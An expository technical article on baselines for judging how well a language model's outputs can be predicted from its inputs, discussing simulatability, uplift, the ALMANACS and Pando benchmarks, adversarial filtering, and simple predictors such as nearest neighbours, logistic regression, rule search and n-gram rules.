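# Baselines for measuring how predictable language model outputs are from their inputs

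## What is being predicted, and why a baseline is needed

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters that are gradually adjusted during training, and nobody can tell how the model will answer a new question by reading them. Interpretability researchers try to make this behaviour understandable, for example by asking the model to explain its own answers or by inspecting its internal computations. To test a method, they often give the resulting explanation to a person or another program and check whether the recipient can predict the model's answers to new questions. But many answers are easy to predict without any explanation, so a good score may not show that the explanation helped. A baseline measures how well the answers can be predicted without the explanation, which lets researchers work out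 how much of the score is due to the explanation.

### The set-up

The *target model* is the model whose outputs someone wants to predict. A researcher asks it a set of questions, records its answers and splits the record into two parts. The *predictor* learns from one part. The other part is *held-out data*. The predictor sees the questions in it but never the answers, which the researcher uses only to score the predictions. A predictor can be a formula, a trained classifier, a second language model or a person. It must have no access to the target model itself, a condition that *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of Yes/No questions, calls crucial. *ConSim* (2025), a test procedure in which a language model predicts the outputs of another AI model, has the same structure in three phases: an introduction to the task, a learning phase with samples and the target model's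 outputs, and an evaluation phase with new samples and no outputs.

The score does not depend on whether the target model is right. If the model classifies a whale as a fish, the correct prediction is "fish".

Success at this task is usually called *simulatability*, but the word's meaning has changed. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) used it for a model so simple that a person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation behind the output. Nobody can do that with a large language model. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) has a weaker requirement, that a person can predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for how much explanations help a predictor, which is a difference between two levels of success rather than a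 level itself. Confusing the two means crediting explanations with successes they did not cause. It is safer to use "simulatability" for the level and *uplift* for the difference.

### When 90% accuracy means nothing

Suppose a shop uses a language model to decide whether customers may return goods, and the model answers Yes to 90% of requests. A researcher writes a summary of the model's apparent policy, gives it to a predictor, and finds that the predictor gets 90% of the held-out answers right. But a predictor that ignores the requests and always predicts Yes also gets 90%, so the result is no evidence that the summary helps. If the model had approved only half of all requests, the same 90% would have been impressive, because always predicting Yes would have been right only half the time.

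A *baseline* is a predictor that uses only inputs and past outputs, and that any explanation or tool has to beat. The simplest baseline always predicts Yes. The most informative is the *no-explanation control*, which gives the same predictor the same example answers and questions but no explanation. Uplift is the improvement over this control. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this comparison. A language model predicts how the target model will answer an altered question, with or without an explanation of the target model's original answer, and the change in score measures how much the explanation helps.

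The match between the two conditions matters because a predictor can learn a lot from past answers alone. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) tested whether the explanations that 18 language models gave for their own answers helped to predict their answers to similar questions. In the main test, the control saw the original question and the target model's answer, but not the explanation. By that measure, the explanations from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, were the least useful of the 18. A side test on the Qwen 3 family used a weaker baseline that saw only the new question, and there Qwen3-0.6B showed the largest gain in its family. Mayne and colleagues attribute this to the model picking the same answer almost every time. A predictor with no past answers guesses badly, but it can learn most of the pattern from a single one, so the gain over the weaker baseline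 includes what the predictor learned from the answer as well as anything it learned from the explanation.

The same reasoning covers *white-box tools*: methods that read a target model's weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes on an input) or its gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes), as opposed to its inputs and outputs alone. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, a benchmark for such tools, prove a bound on what they can add. Let *D* be the recorded question-answer pairs, *V* any explanation the target model gave in words, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new question and *Y* the target model's answer to it. Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that has *X* and the material in brackets. Then

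0 ≤ Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc\*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √( ½ · I(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*) )

The term I on the right, the conditional mutual information, is the amount that *W* reveals about *Y* to someone who already knows *D*, *V* and *X*. If the tool only repeats what the examples have shown, this term and the largest possible uplift are both zero, however accurately the tool describes the model. The difference on the left cannot be negative because the best possible predictor ignores useless material. Real predictors do not always ignore it, so their measured uplift can be negative.

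### From a constant guess to the ceiling

The table lists several reference points between a constant guess and a perfect forecast, ordered from weakest to strongest. The scores for the shop's model are invented.

| Reference point | What the predictor works from | Invented accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | The most common answer in the record | 90% |
| Simple learned predictor | A formula fitted to past requests and answers | 92% |
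| Capable language model, no explanations | Some past requests and answers, placed in its prompt | 94% |
| The same language model, with explanations | The same requests and answers, plus explanations | 95% |
| Limit set by the target model's inconsistency | The target model's most likely answer to every request | 97% |

On these figures, the explanations raised accuracy by one point out of a possible three. Reporting only "95% accuracy with explanations" would be accurate but would leave out how much the explanations added.

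A simple learned predictor takes numbers as input, so a researcher may first turn each question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The predictor can then copy the target model's answer to the past question with the closest embedding, or fit a weighted sum of the numbers to estimate the probability of a Yes. Neither method uses any knowledge of how the target model works.

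A capable language model used as a predictor can draw on general knowledge as well as the examples it is given. Poché and colleagues separate the two with a pair of baselines that include no explanations. In one, the predictor gets only a description of the task, and in the other it also gets examples with the target model's outputs. On several datasets, the description alone gave an accuracy above 70%. The target model had answered half of the test items correctly, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would have scored 50%. The predictor must therefore have given many of the same wrong answers as the target model before seeing any of them.

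The order in the table is the expected one, but it doesn't always hold. For one of the two target models in ALMANACS, copying the nearest past answer predicted worse than a plain average. It therefore makes sense to run several baselines and compare the explanation with the best one.

The ceiling exists because language models usually generate text with some randomness. If the target model says Yes to a certain request 70 times in 100, the best forecast is Yes, and it will be wrong 30 times in 100. If *p* is the probability of Yes, a predictor's expected accuracy on that question is at most the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, and the ceiling is the average of this maximum over all questions. Mayne and colleagues estimated it for two target models by asking them the same questions many times and calculating the score of an oracle that always predicts the most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, explanations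 closed 35.6% of the gap between the control's accuracy and 100%, and the oracle would have closed 77.8%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 34.9% and 91.0%. Randomness therefore explains only a minority of the remaining errors, although for Qwen3-32B it made more than a fifth of the gap impossible to close. A test that scores predicted probabilities, such as ALMANACS, avoids this particular ceiling, since a prediction of "70% Yes" would be exactly right.

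### Necessary but not sufficient

Researchers want to know whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and complete, meaning that it covers all of the model's behaviour. Nobody can check this directly, because there is no true account of the model's reasoning to compare the explanation with. Mills and colleagues argue that a totally faithful and complete explanation would, by definition, allow accurate prediction on new inputs, so predictive success is a necessary condition for faithfulness and completeness together. Predictive success is also easy to measure, and it allows very different kinds of explanation to be compared on one scale.

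The argument assumes that the predictor can use the information it receives. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* that a model's raw weights are perfectly faithful to the model, yet people can predict almost nothing from them. Zero uplift may therefore mean that the predictor failed to use the explanation. Before concluding that the explanation is uninformative, a researcher should show that the same predictor improves when given an explanation known to be informative. Mills and colleagues ran a check of this kind.

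A program that is given the target model's weights and can run them will predict the model's outputs perfectly, because it is then a copy of the model, but this doesn't help anyone understand the model. Mills and colleagues use this case to show that prediction is not sufficient for understanding, and they want a predictor that can benefit only from explanations a person could read.

That requirement rules out the copied weights, but a readable explanation can also pass the test without describing how the model decides. Suppose the shop's model refuses returns on old purchases but judges age by the order number instead of the date. An explanation that cites the date will predict the model's answers very well as long as newer orders have higher numbers. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues more generally that tests that look only at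 outputs check whether those outputs are consistent, and that a model may pass just because nobody has yet found the input that breaks the pattern. Failures are also hard to interpret. According to *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022), a wrong prediction shows that something in the user's picture of the model contradicts the model, but not necessarily what. Prediction tests are best used to reject explanations that give a capable reader no information, because they cannot confirm that the remaining explanations are correct.

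### The human study behind the method

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) proposed two experiments of this kind. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they must say what change to an input would produce a different output. Hase and Bansal ran a controlled study based on this proposal. They reported that no earlier evaluation had included a baseline of examples without explanations.

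Their target models were small neural networks. One classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other used tabular data to classify whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The predictors were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, a student studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on 16 or 32 new inputs. The student then reviewed the same examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, the student saw an input, its true label, the model's output and an edited version of the input. The student then predicted the output for the edited version, first without and then with an explanation of the original output.

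Hase and Bansal chose the items so that right and wrong outputs appeared equally often, as did positive and negative ones. A student who always gave the true label, or always gave the same answer, would therefore score 50%. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits left the output unchanged, so always guessing "no change" would also score 50%.

They tested five kinds of explanation:

- LIME fits a simple linear model around one input and lists the features with their weights.
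- Anchor gives a rule that makes the same output highly likely whenever it applies.
- The prototype method shows the most similar known case.
- The decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that flips the output.
- The composite combines the other four.

Before seeing any explanation, students correctly predicted 62.7% of outputs on the reviews and 70.7% on the income data. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points, and the prototype method raised it by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test. No other result was statistically significant.

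Even those two gains call for caution, because Hase and Bansal report twenty such comparisons, and at their 5% threshold chance alone would produce about one success. The margins of error are 8 to 13 points either way, so the tests could also have missed modest real effects. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between rounds to the explanations, but in the forward test, seeing the same examples a second time might also have helped. That would have inflated the gains, which makes their small number more striking.

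The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions. People may like an explanation that does not help them predict the model's outputs, so collecting ratings does not replace testing their predictions.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the same two-round comparison to language models' explanations of their own answers, with both people and language models as predictors. A language model called afresh for each prediction has no memory of the previous round, so practice cannot be mistaken for uplift. Using language models as predictors also makes large samples practical. Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses in all, while Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of questions for their target models,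 enough to detect gains of a few points.

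## Choosing the questions and recording the model's answers

A baseline's score depends on the questions as much as on the target model. A model that refuses every dangerous request looks perfectly predictable when tested only on such requests, but may look unpredictable on moral dilemmas. Researchers who report a model's predictability should therefore say where their questions came from and which ones they discarded. ALMANACS is a good case to study because Mills and colleagues give a reason for each of these choices and checked several of them against data.

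### From template to question

The benchmark covers 12 topics relevant to AI safety, including ethical reasoning and the behaviour of advanced AI systems. For each topic, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote templates, which are short scenarios that end in a Yes/No question and contain five gaps, called *slots*. Each slot has 15 possible phrases, called *values*. Mills and colleagues kept 15 templates per topic, or 180 in total. From each template they generated 500 questions for training predictors and 50 for testing them, which gave 90,000 training questions and 9,000 test questions.

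An invented template of the same form might read:

> You run the scheduling software at [workplace]. [Person] asks you to [request] so that [aim]. You expect that [consequence]. Do you do it?

| Slot | Some values in the training questions | A value found only in the test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | a hospital; a bus company | a prison |
| Person | The night manager; A new trainee | The owner |
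| Request | hide a delay from the public; delete last week's records | read a colleague's messages |
| Aim | a colleague keeps her job; the budget goes through | an inspection goes smoothly |
| Consequence | nobody will check; a journalist will find out | a court will ask for the logs |

A template with five slots and 15 values for each can produce 15⁵ = 759,375 different questions, so 550 is less than a tenth of a percent of the total. Templates make it easy to write many questions that differ in known respects. But questions from the same template share most of their words, so a predictor that misjudges one scenario may miss all 50 of its test questions in the same direction. When judging whether one predictor is better than another, it is safer to treat the test set as 180 scenarios than as 9,000 separate questions.

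### Recording a probability instead of a word

The two target models are flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl, with 3 billion parameters, and vicuna-7b-v1.3, with 7 billion. Both are small, openly available models.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it knows. Several tokens can express the same answer, for example "Yes" and "yes". Mills and colleagues therefore worked with two groups, the Yes-like and the No-like tokens. If *S*(Yes) and *S*(No) are the total probabilities of the two groups, the recorded answer is

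*p*(Yes) = *S*(Yes) / (*S*(Yes) + *S*(No))

Suppose a model gives 42% to "Yes", 6% to "yes", 28% to "No" and 4% to "no", with the remaining 20% spread over other tokens. Then *S*(Yes) is 48%, *S*(No) is 32%, and the recorded probability of Yes is 48/80, or 60%.

This takes one run of the model per question. Estimating the same probability from sampled answers, with a margin of error of five percentage points, would take about 400 answers per question, or nearly 40 million for each target model.

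The formula ignores any probability the model puts on answers other than Yes and No. If a model puts 3% on Yes-like tokens, 1% on No-like tokens and nearly all the rest on "It depends", the recorded probability of Yes is 75%, although the model would hardly ever say Yes. A researcher who uses this method on a new model should check how much probability the two groups receive in total. The method also requires access to the token probabilities, and it works poorly for models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Their answers depend on the reasoning, which can change from one run to the next, so the researcher has to ask the same question many times instead.

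### Questions without a correct answer

If a target model answers 95% of school chemistry questions correctly, a predictor that can answer them all correctly can predict about 95% of the model's outputs without using the model's past answers. That score would measure the predictor's ability in chemistry. The problem gets worse as target models improve, because a model that makes no mistakes is perfectly predictable to any predictor that can answer the questions.

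Mills and colleagues avoided this by using questions with no objectively correct answer and with unusual premises meant to bring out behaviour specific to one model. Other researchers keep factual questions but select them so that the target model answers half of them correctly.

Even when a question has no correct answer, most models may answer it the same way. For example, most chat models would decline to help someone poison a neighbour, and a predictor could guess this without having seen any of them. To check for this, Mills and colleagues compared the answers of their two target models and found only a weak correlation. Knowing how one model answers these questions helps little in predicting the other's answers, so the wording of a question alone does not determine the answer.

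This check is reassuring about the two models in the benchmark, but the result may not hold for others. Small models can disagree because their answers are erratic, and two larger models trained on similar data could share more habits. The description-only baseline of Poché and colleagues is a reason for concern, because it gave many of the same wrong answers as the target model without having seen any of them. Anyone building a new set of questions can test for shared habits by adding a baseline that copies a different language model's answers.

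### New slot values in the test

In the invented template, each training value would appear in at least 33 of the 500 training questions on average, which is enough to estimate how much "a hospital" or "nobody will check" raises or lowers the probability of Yes. If the test questions used the same values, a predictor could add up five such estimates from a table of 75 and often come close to the target model's answer, without any account of why the model responds as it does. Predicting answers to new combinations of familiar values in this way is called *interpolation*.

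Mills and colleagues prevented this by reserving some slot values for the test set. The reserved values create a *distribution shift*, a systematic difference between the inputs a predictor learned from and those it is tested on. To predict the answer about a prison, for example, the predictor has to work out which workplaces in its training data the target model would treat similarly. An explanation that only summarises past answers is less useful under this shift, but one that correctly identifies what the model responds to should still apply. Mills and colleagues therefore included the shift to encourage faithful explanations.

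They also tested logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of embedding numbers, and its error rose under the shift. It can still get some information from new values, however, since the embedding of "a prison" may lie close to those of workplaces in the training data.

The shift is also quite narrow. Every test question comes from a template that the predictor saw 500 times in training. If the target model usually says No in that scenario, whatever the details, a predictor that has learned this has a large advantage. ALMANACS scores therefore show how well a predictor handles new details in a familiar scenario. Unfamiliar scenarios would probably be harder to predict, and explanations might be more useful there, because the past answers would be less relevant.

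### Discarding the easy templates

GPT-4 wrote more templates than the benchmark needed, and Mills and colleagues used two filters to choose among them.

The first filter dropped templates on which the target model's answers hardly varied, using a threshold of 0.1. If a model's probability of Yes stays between 90% and 94% whatever goes into the slots, a constant guess of 92% is never more than two percentage points off. No explanation can improve much on that guess, so including such templates would make any real difference between predictors look smaller.

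The second filter uses *adversarial filtering*, which means using a predictor to find the easy items and then removing them. Mills and colleagues ran logistic regression on every template and kept the 15 in each topic that it predicted worst. They wanted to avoid a benchmark on which a simple formula does so well that explanations have no room to help. They checked and found that the filtering increased the error of logistic regression, though some increase was almost inevitable because they had selected the templates it predicted worst.

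This has a consequence for how to read the baseline's score. The following argument is reasoning from the design, not a measurement. Take two predictors, logistic regression and some rival, with the same average error of 0.20 over all the candidate templates. Each has some templates on which it does badly, and these only partly coincide. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors across templates. If the errors of both predictors vary by similar amounts and are linearly related, then

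rise in the rival's error = *ρ* × rise in the error of logistic regression

Suppose *ρ* is 0.6 and logistic regression has an average error of 0.30 on the templates that pass the filter. The rival predictor's average error is then 0.26, so two equally good predictors appear to differ by 0.04, and both look worse than they are on the full set. If the researcher uses the same answers to choose the templates and to compute the final score, the gap widens further, because some templates will have looked hard for logistic regression only by chance.

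There is experimental evidence for this kind of bias from a related setting. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied filtered tests of language understanding, where the task is to give the correct answer and not to predict another model. They adapted an algorithm called AFLite, which works in rounds:

1. Turn every question into a list of numbers, using a model chosen as the adversary.
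2. Train many weak classifiers on random parts of the training data.
3. Remove the questions that more than a set share of these classifiers answer correctly.
4. Repeat until a round removes few questions.

They did this with 18 different adversaries on four datasets, then tested all 18 models on each filtered set. Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for all the models. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. A tested model that shared its pretrained base with the adversary nearly always fell in the ranking, typically by several places, and never rose. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall.

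Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in an existing dataset of questions that people had written to fool a particular model. On the two rounds of questions written against RoBERTa-Large, most models scored no better than chance, while RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance. They advise evaluating a range of models and not measuring a test's difficulty with the adversary model used to create it. ALMANACS departs from this advice by using logistic regression both to select the templates and to measure difficulty in the checks.

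The bias in ALMANACS is probably milder than in these experiments. AFLite removes individual questions, leaving only the hard ones, whereas Mills and colleagues removed whole templates, and a template that is hard on average can still contain many easy questions. They also report that logistic regression was still the best simple baseline after filtering. Since the filter put logistic regression at a disadvantage, its lead was probably at least as large before filtering.

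Both filters removed predictable templates, so the ALMANACS scores understate how predictable the target model is in general. The filtering affects claims about this general predictability most, but it also biases comparisons between logistic regression and a language model acting as predictor in the language model's favour. Comparisons of the same language model with and without explanations are safer, because the filtering did not select against either condition.

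Even there, the filter may have an indirect effect. When a target model follows a simple policy on a template, such as refusing whenever the request involves deception, logistic regression may pick it up, and a person could state it in one sentence. The filter would tend to remove such templates, where a short explanation is most likely to be accurate. The remaining templates may include scenarios in which the model reacts erratically to small changes of wording. An explanation that fails on these might still work on the templates that Mills and colleagues discarded. The simplest remedy is to set aside a random sample of templates before any adversarial filtering and report the baseline's score on that sample as well.

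### More capable target models

A benchmark made for small models would soon lose its value if more capable models were easier to predict, as they would be on factual questions, where they make fewer mistakes. Mills and colleagues checked ALMANACS for this problem by comparing logistic regression's error in predicting each language model's answers with that model's score on a hard ethics test. Logistic regression was worse at predicting the models that scored higher.

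One explanation is that a more capable model's answers depend on more of the scenario. If the effect of a journalist finding out depends on who made the request and why, a weighted sum will have trouble capturing it. But the same result could arise if more capable models give probabilities closer to 0% or 100%. Suppose one model's probability of answering Yes is 40% on half the questions and 60% on the other half, while a second model's is 5% and 95% on the same halves. A constant guess of 50% is off by 10 points for the first model and 45 points for the second, although the pattern to be learned is the same. A researcher could separate these explanations by testing whether logistic regression's relative advantage over a constant guess shrinks as capability grows.

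Until someone does this, the result is good evidence that the questions do not become trivial as models improve, but weaker evidence that the models' behaviour becomes more complicated. The two target models are also far less capable than the leading models of 2026, so the trend gives no basis for estimating the baseline's error on those.

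## Fitting the simple predictors

Once the answers are recorded, a baseline takes only a few lines of code to build. Mills and colleagues fit four simple predictors to the ALMANACS record: the average answer, the nearest past answer, the mean of the three nearest answers, and logistic regression. They fit each one separately for every template, so a forecast about the scheduling software uses only the 500 training questions about that software.

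In the formulas below, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the training questions of one template, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the target model's recorded probabilities of Yes, and *ŷ*(*x*) is the forecast for a new question *x*.

### The average answer

*ŷ*(*x*) = (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₙ) / *n*

This predictor uses the template's average and ignores the details of the new question. It is harder to beat than it looks, because each template's average already reflects how the target model tends to answer in that scenario. A predictor that beats it can tell apart questions *within* a scenario.

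A single average over all templates would be a much weaker baseline. Suppose a model answers Yes with 90% probability on every question in half of the templates and 10% on every question in the rest. The overall average is 50%, which is wrong by 40 percentage points on every question, while the template averages are exactly right. An explanation that only names the scenarios in which the model tends to refuse would look very informative if the overall average were the baseline.

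### Copying the nearest answers

The nearest-neighbour predictor copies the answer to the training question whose embedding is most similar to that of the new question. Mills and colleagues compute the embeddings with all-mpnet-base-v2, a public model that represents a text by 768 numbers, and measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *u* and *v*:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

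Here *u* · *v* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With *e*(*x*) for the embedding of *x*, the forecast is

*ŷ*(*x*) = *y*ⱼ, where *j* is the training question that maximises cos(*e*(*x*), *e*(*x*ⱼ))

A single neighbour may have an unusual answer. The three-neighbour version reduces this risk by averaging the answers to the three most similar questions, though some of these are less similar than the nearest one. On ALMANACS, three neighbours gave a lower average error than one for both target models.

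Template questions are difficult for this method. An ALMANACS question averages 97 words, and the slot values supply only about 27% of them. All questions from a template therefore have similar embeddings, and which one is nearest depends on small differences. If each slot takes 15 values equally often, only about 1.3 of 500 training questions will share three or more of their five values with a new question. The nearest question will therefore usually differ from the new one in at least two values, any of which may determine the target model's answer.

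Whether the nearest neighbour predicts better than the template average depends on the topic. For flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl, one of the two target models, the nearest neighbour's mean error in predicting the recorded probability was 0.11 on questions about hiring, compared with 0.20 for the template average. On moral dilemmas, the mean error was 0.26 for the nearest neighbour and 0.24 for the template average. Similarly worded questions tended to get similar answers on hiring, but much less so on moral dilemmas.

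A predictor that beats the nearest-neighbour baseline does more than retrieve a similar case. But on topics such as moral dilemmas, where a constant prediction is more accurate than the nearest neighbour, beating the neighbour shows little unless the predictor also beats the constant.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression looks for a trend across all the training questions. It adds a constant *b* to the weighted sum of the embedding's numbers and converts the result into a probability:

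*ŷ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* · *e*(*x*) + *b*)))

The weights *a* and the constant *b* are those that minimise the cross-entropy loss on the training questions:

*L*(*a*, *b*) = −Σ [ *y*ᵢ ln *ŷ*(*x*ᵢ) + (1 − *y*ᵢ) ln(1 − *ŷ*(*x*ᵢ)) ]

The loss uses the recorded probabilities directly, so they do not need to be rounded to Yes or No. Gradient descent finds the minimum by changing the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

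Two of the baseline formulas printed in the ALMANACS paper are wrong. The logistic regression loss lacks the minus sign before the sum, which appears in the standard form given on the software documentation page *Logistic Regression*. Without it, the loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the forecasts move towards 0 or 1, away from the recorded answers. The nearest-neighbour formula uses the *minimum* similarity, which selects the least similar training question. Both are almost certainly typesetting errors. Logistic regression could not have been the best simple baseline on ALMANACS if the code had minimised the printed loss. The paper also omits the minus sign from exp(*ax* + *b*) in the probability formula, but this is harmless because it only reverses the signs of the fitted weights.

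In a weighted sum, the effect of each number in the embedding does not depend on the other numbers. A predictor that beats logistic regression therefore uses patterns that a weighted sum misses, such as exceptions to the trend, or information about a new phrase that the embedding does not capture. Because the ALMANACS templates were filtered, logistic regression is easier to beat on them than on an unselected set.

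### Five questions on a line

To see how the predictors differ, suppose each embedding is a single number and the target model has answered five training questions. This example uses ordinary distance to find the nearest questions, because cosine similarity compares only directions and a line has just two.

| Position of the question | Recorded probability of Yes | Fitted by logistic regression |
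|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The new question is at position 3. The four forecasts are:

- **Average:** (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 5 = 0.50
- **Nearest neighbour:** the answer at position 2, which is 0.90
- **Three neighbours:** (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.73
- **Logistic regression:** 27/28, or about 0.96

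The logistic regression has a slope of ln 3 and an intercept of 0, so the odds of a Yes at position *x* are 3 to the power of *x*. They are 1 to 1 at position 0, 3 to 1 at position 1, 9 to 1 at position 2 and 27 to 1 at position 3. The differences between the recorded and fitted probabilities (recorded minus fitted) are 0, −0.05, 0.10, −0.05 and 0, in order of position. At the minimum of the loss, these differences must add up to zero, and so must the differences multiplied by their positions. Both conditions hold and the loss has only one minimum, so this fit is the best one.

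Only logistic regression extrapolates. The other forecasts are averages of recorded answers, so they always stay within the range of those answers, 0.10 to 0.90. The nearest neighbour gives 0.90 at position 3 and would still give 0.90 at position 300. In the fitted logistic regression, each step to the right triples the odds, even beyond the data. This is useful when a test question contains a more extreme version of something in the training questions, as may happen with the slot values that Mills and colleagues reserved for the test.

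Extrapolating a trend becomes a fault when the trend does not continue. Suppose the position represents how much money a request would save, and the target model answers Yes more often as the savings grow but No when the amount is implausibly large. If the true probability at position 3 is 0.30, logistic regression is wrong by 0.66, the nearest neighbour by 0.60 and the average by only 0.20. The five recorded answers contain no evidence of the change. Logistic regression is also the most confident of the four predictors, so a measure that penalizes confident errors would rank it last by a wide margin.

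### Restraining the weights

Logistic regression has little room to overfit when each embedding is a single number and there are only five questions. On ALMANACS, it has 768 weights and only 500 training questions, so it can usually reproduce every training answer exactly, including quirks that will not recur in the test questions.

The usual remedy is *regularisation*, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. The formula that Mills and colleagues print has no such term, though their code may add one. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect, because the weights have less time to grow. Anyone who rebuilds the baseline has to choose the penalty and the stopping point, and should report both.

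The choice can change the forecast noticeably. In the five-point example, adding 0.41 times the squared slope to the loss reduces the slope from ln 3 to ln 2. This lowers the forecast at position 3 from 27/28 (0.96) to 8/9 (0.89), slightly below the nearest neighbour's forecast. The penalty makes the baseline worse if the trend continues, but better if the trend was partly noise.

The embedding of a new slot value can differ from the training embeddings in a direction in which they never varied, so the training answers can't determine the weight for that direction. Gradient descent that starts from zero leaves this weight at zero, and the difference then has no effect on the forecast. A different starting weight would give a different forecast from the same data.

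The safest procedure is to try several penalties on held-out training questions and keep the best. Mills and colleagues held out 50 questions per template when they measured the effect of new slot values, and a similar set would serve here. Ideally, it should include some slot values absent from the rest of the training data, since a penalty that works on familiar phrases may be too weak for new ones. Without this tuning, the baseline may be poor for reasons unrelated to the target model, and a poor baseline makes any explanation compared with it look better than it is.

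### Searching for a rule

Embeddings are a reasonable choice when nobody knows what kind of pattern the target model follows. But if a researcher suspects, for example, that a model that screens applications follows something like a checklist, it makes sense to search for checklists that fit the recorded answers.

*Pando* includes a baseline of this kind. Its target models are small language models that Zhong and colleagues trained to follow hidden decision trees. A decision tree checks one property of the input at a time, and the result of each check determines the next check or the final answer. Each input has ten named fields, such as the price and condition of a used car, and the hidden tree depends on one to four of them. The predictor sees ten inputs with the target model's Yes/No answers. Zhong and colleagues' *tree voting* then works as follows:

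1. Generate 200,000 random trees, 50,000 for each depth from one to four checks.
2. Discard every tree that gets any of the ten recorded answers wrong.
3. For a new input, collect the answers of the remaining trees and forecast the majority answer.
4. If fewer than five trees remain, forecast the more common of the recorded answers instead.

This can do better than copying a neighbour, and an invented example shows why. A shop's model has answered four return requests, and the predictor has to forecast its answer to a fifth.

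| Request | Receipt | Opened | Club member | Bought on sale | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | Yes |
| B | no | no | no | yes | No |
| C | yes | no | no | no | Yes |
| D | no | yes | no | no | No |
| New | no | yes | yes | yes | ? |

The new request matches A in three of the four fields and every other request in at most two, so a nearest-neighbour predictor that counts matching fields predicts Yes. But the new request differs from A in the receipt field, and the only single-check rule that fits all four answers is "Yes if there is a receipt", which predicts No. The nearest-neighbour predictor weights every field equally, whereas the rule search can learn from the answers which fields matter.

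Longer rules also fit. "Yes for club members, and for everyone else only with a receipt" agrees with all four answers but gives Yes for the new request. The examples don't determine which rule is right, so the predictor takes a vote among the rules that fit. With few examples, many wrong rules fit. Even if the ten answers in *Pando* were coin tosses, each candidate tree would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching them all, and about 195 of the 200,000 would match on average. Finding a matching tree is therefore no evidence that the target model uses it. The matching trees are more informative as a group. Zhong and colleagues count how often each field appears in them and treat the fields with above-average counts as the ones that probably matter.

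Tree voting did far better than the nearest neighbour in *Pando*, which makes it a stricter test for an explanation or tool. A language model given a tool's output might beat the nearest neighbour without using that output, just by guessing that the target model follows a short rule and finding one that fits the examples. Tree voting already looks for short rules that fit the examples. If the hidden rules came from the same distribution as the candidate trees and the target models followed them perfectly, a vote over all consistent trees would be the best forecast from the examples alone, and any reliable improvement on it would have to come from additional information. Neither condition holds exactly in *Pando*, but both are close enough to make tree voting hard to beat.

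The advantage of rule search depends on knowing the right form of rule in advance. Zhong and colleagues built the target models, so they knew that the rules were trees and which fields the trees could use. For an ordinary language model, a researcher has to guess the form. If the guess is wrong, few candidate rules may fit the answers, or those that fit may do so by chance. Rule search is therefore best used alongside the embedding methods rather than in place of them.

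### Predicting the next word

The predictors so far forecast one answer to a whole question, but a language model's most basic output is a probability for every possible next token. The classic simple predictor of these probabilities is the *n-gram* rule, which looks up the last few tokens in a body of text and counts which tokens followed them. If "a small boat" occurs 40 times and "sailed" comes next 10 times, the rule gives "sailed" a probability of 25%.

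*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tested how closely such rules match the predictions of transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The counts came from the models' training text. Each rule looks at up to the last seven tokens and keeps each one, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard. After "a small boat", one rule counts what followed that exact phrase. Another drops "small" and counts what followed "a boat". A third replaces "small" with a wildcard and counts what followed "a", any single word, and "boat". These choices give several hundred rules.

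At each position in a held-out text, Nguyen selected the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. The table shows how often the selected rule and the model had the same most likely token. The TinyStories model has 160 million parameters and was trained on simple children's stories, while the Wikipedia model has 1.4 billion parameters.

| Forecast of the model's top token | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
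|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule: the longest recent context found in the training text | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Closest rule among unbroken contexts of up to seven tokens | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| Closest rule among all rules | 78.9% | 67.7% |
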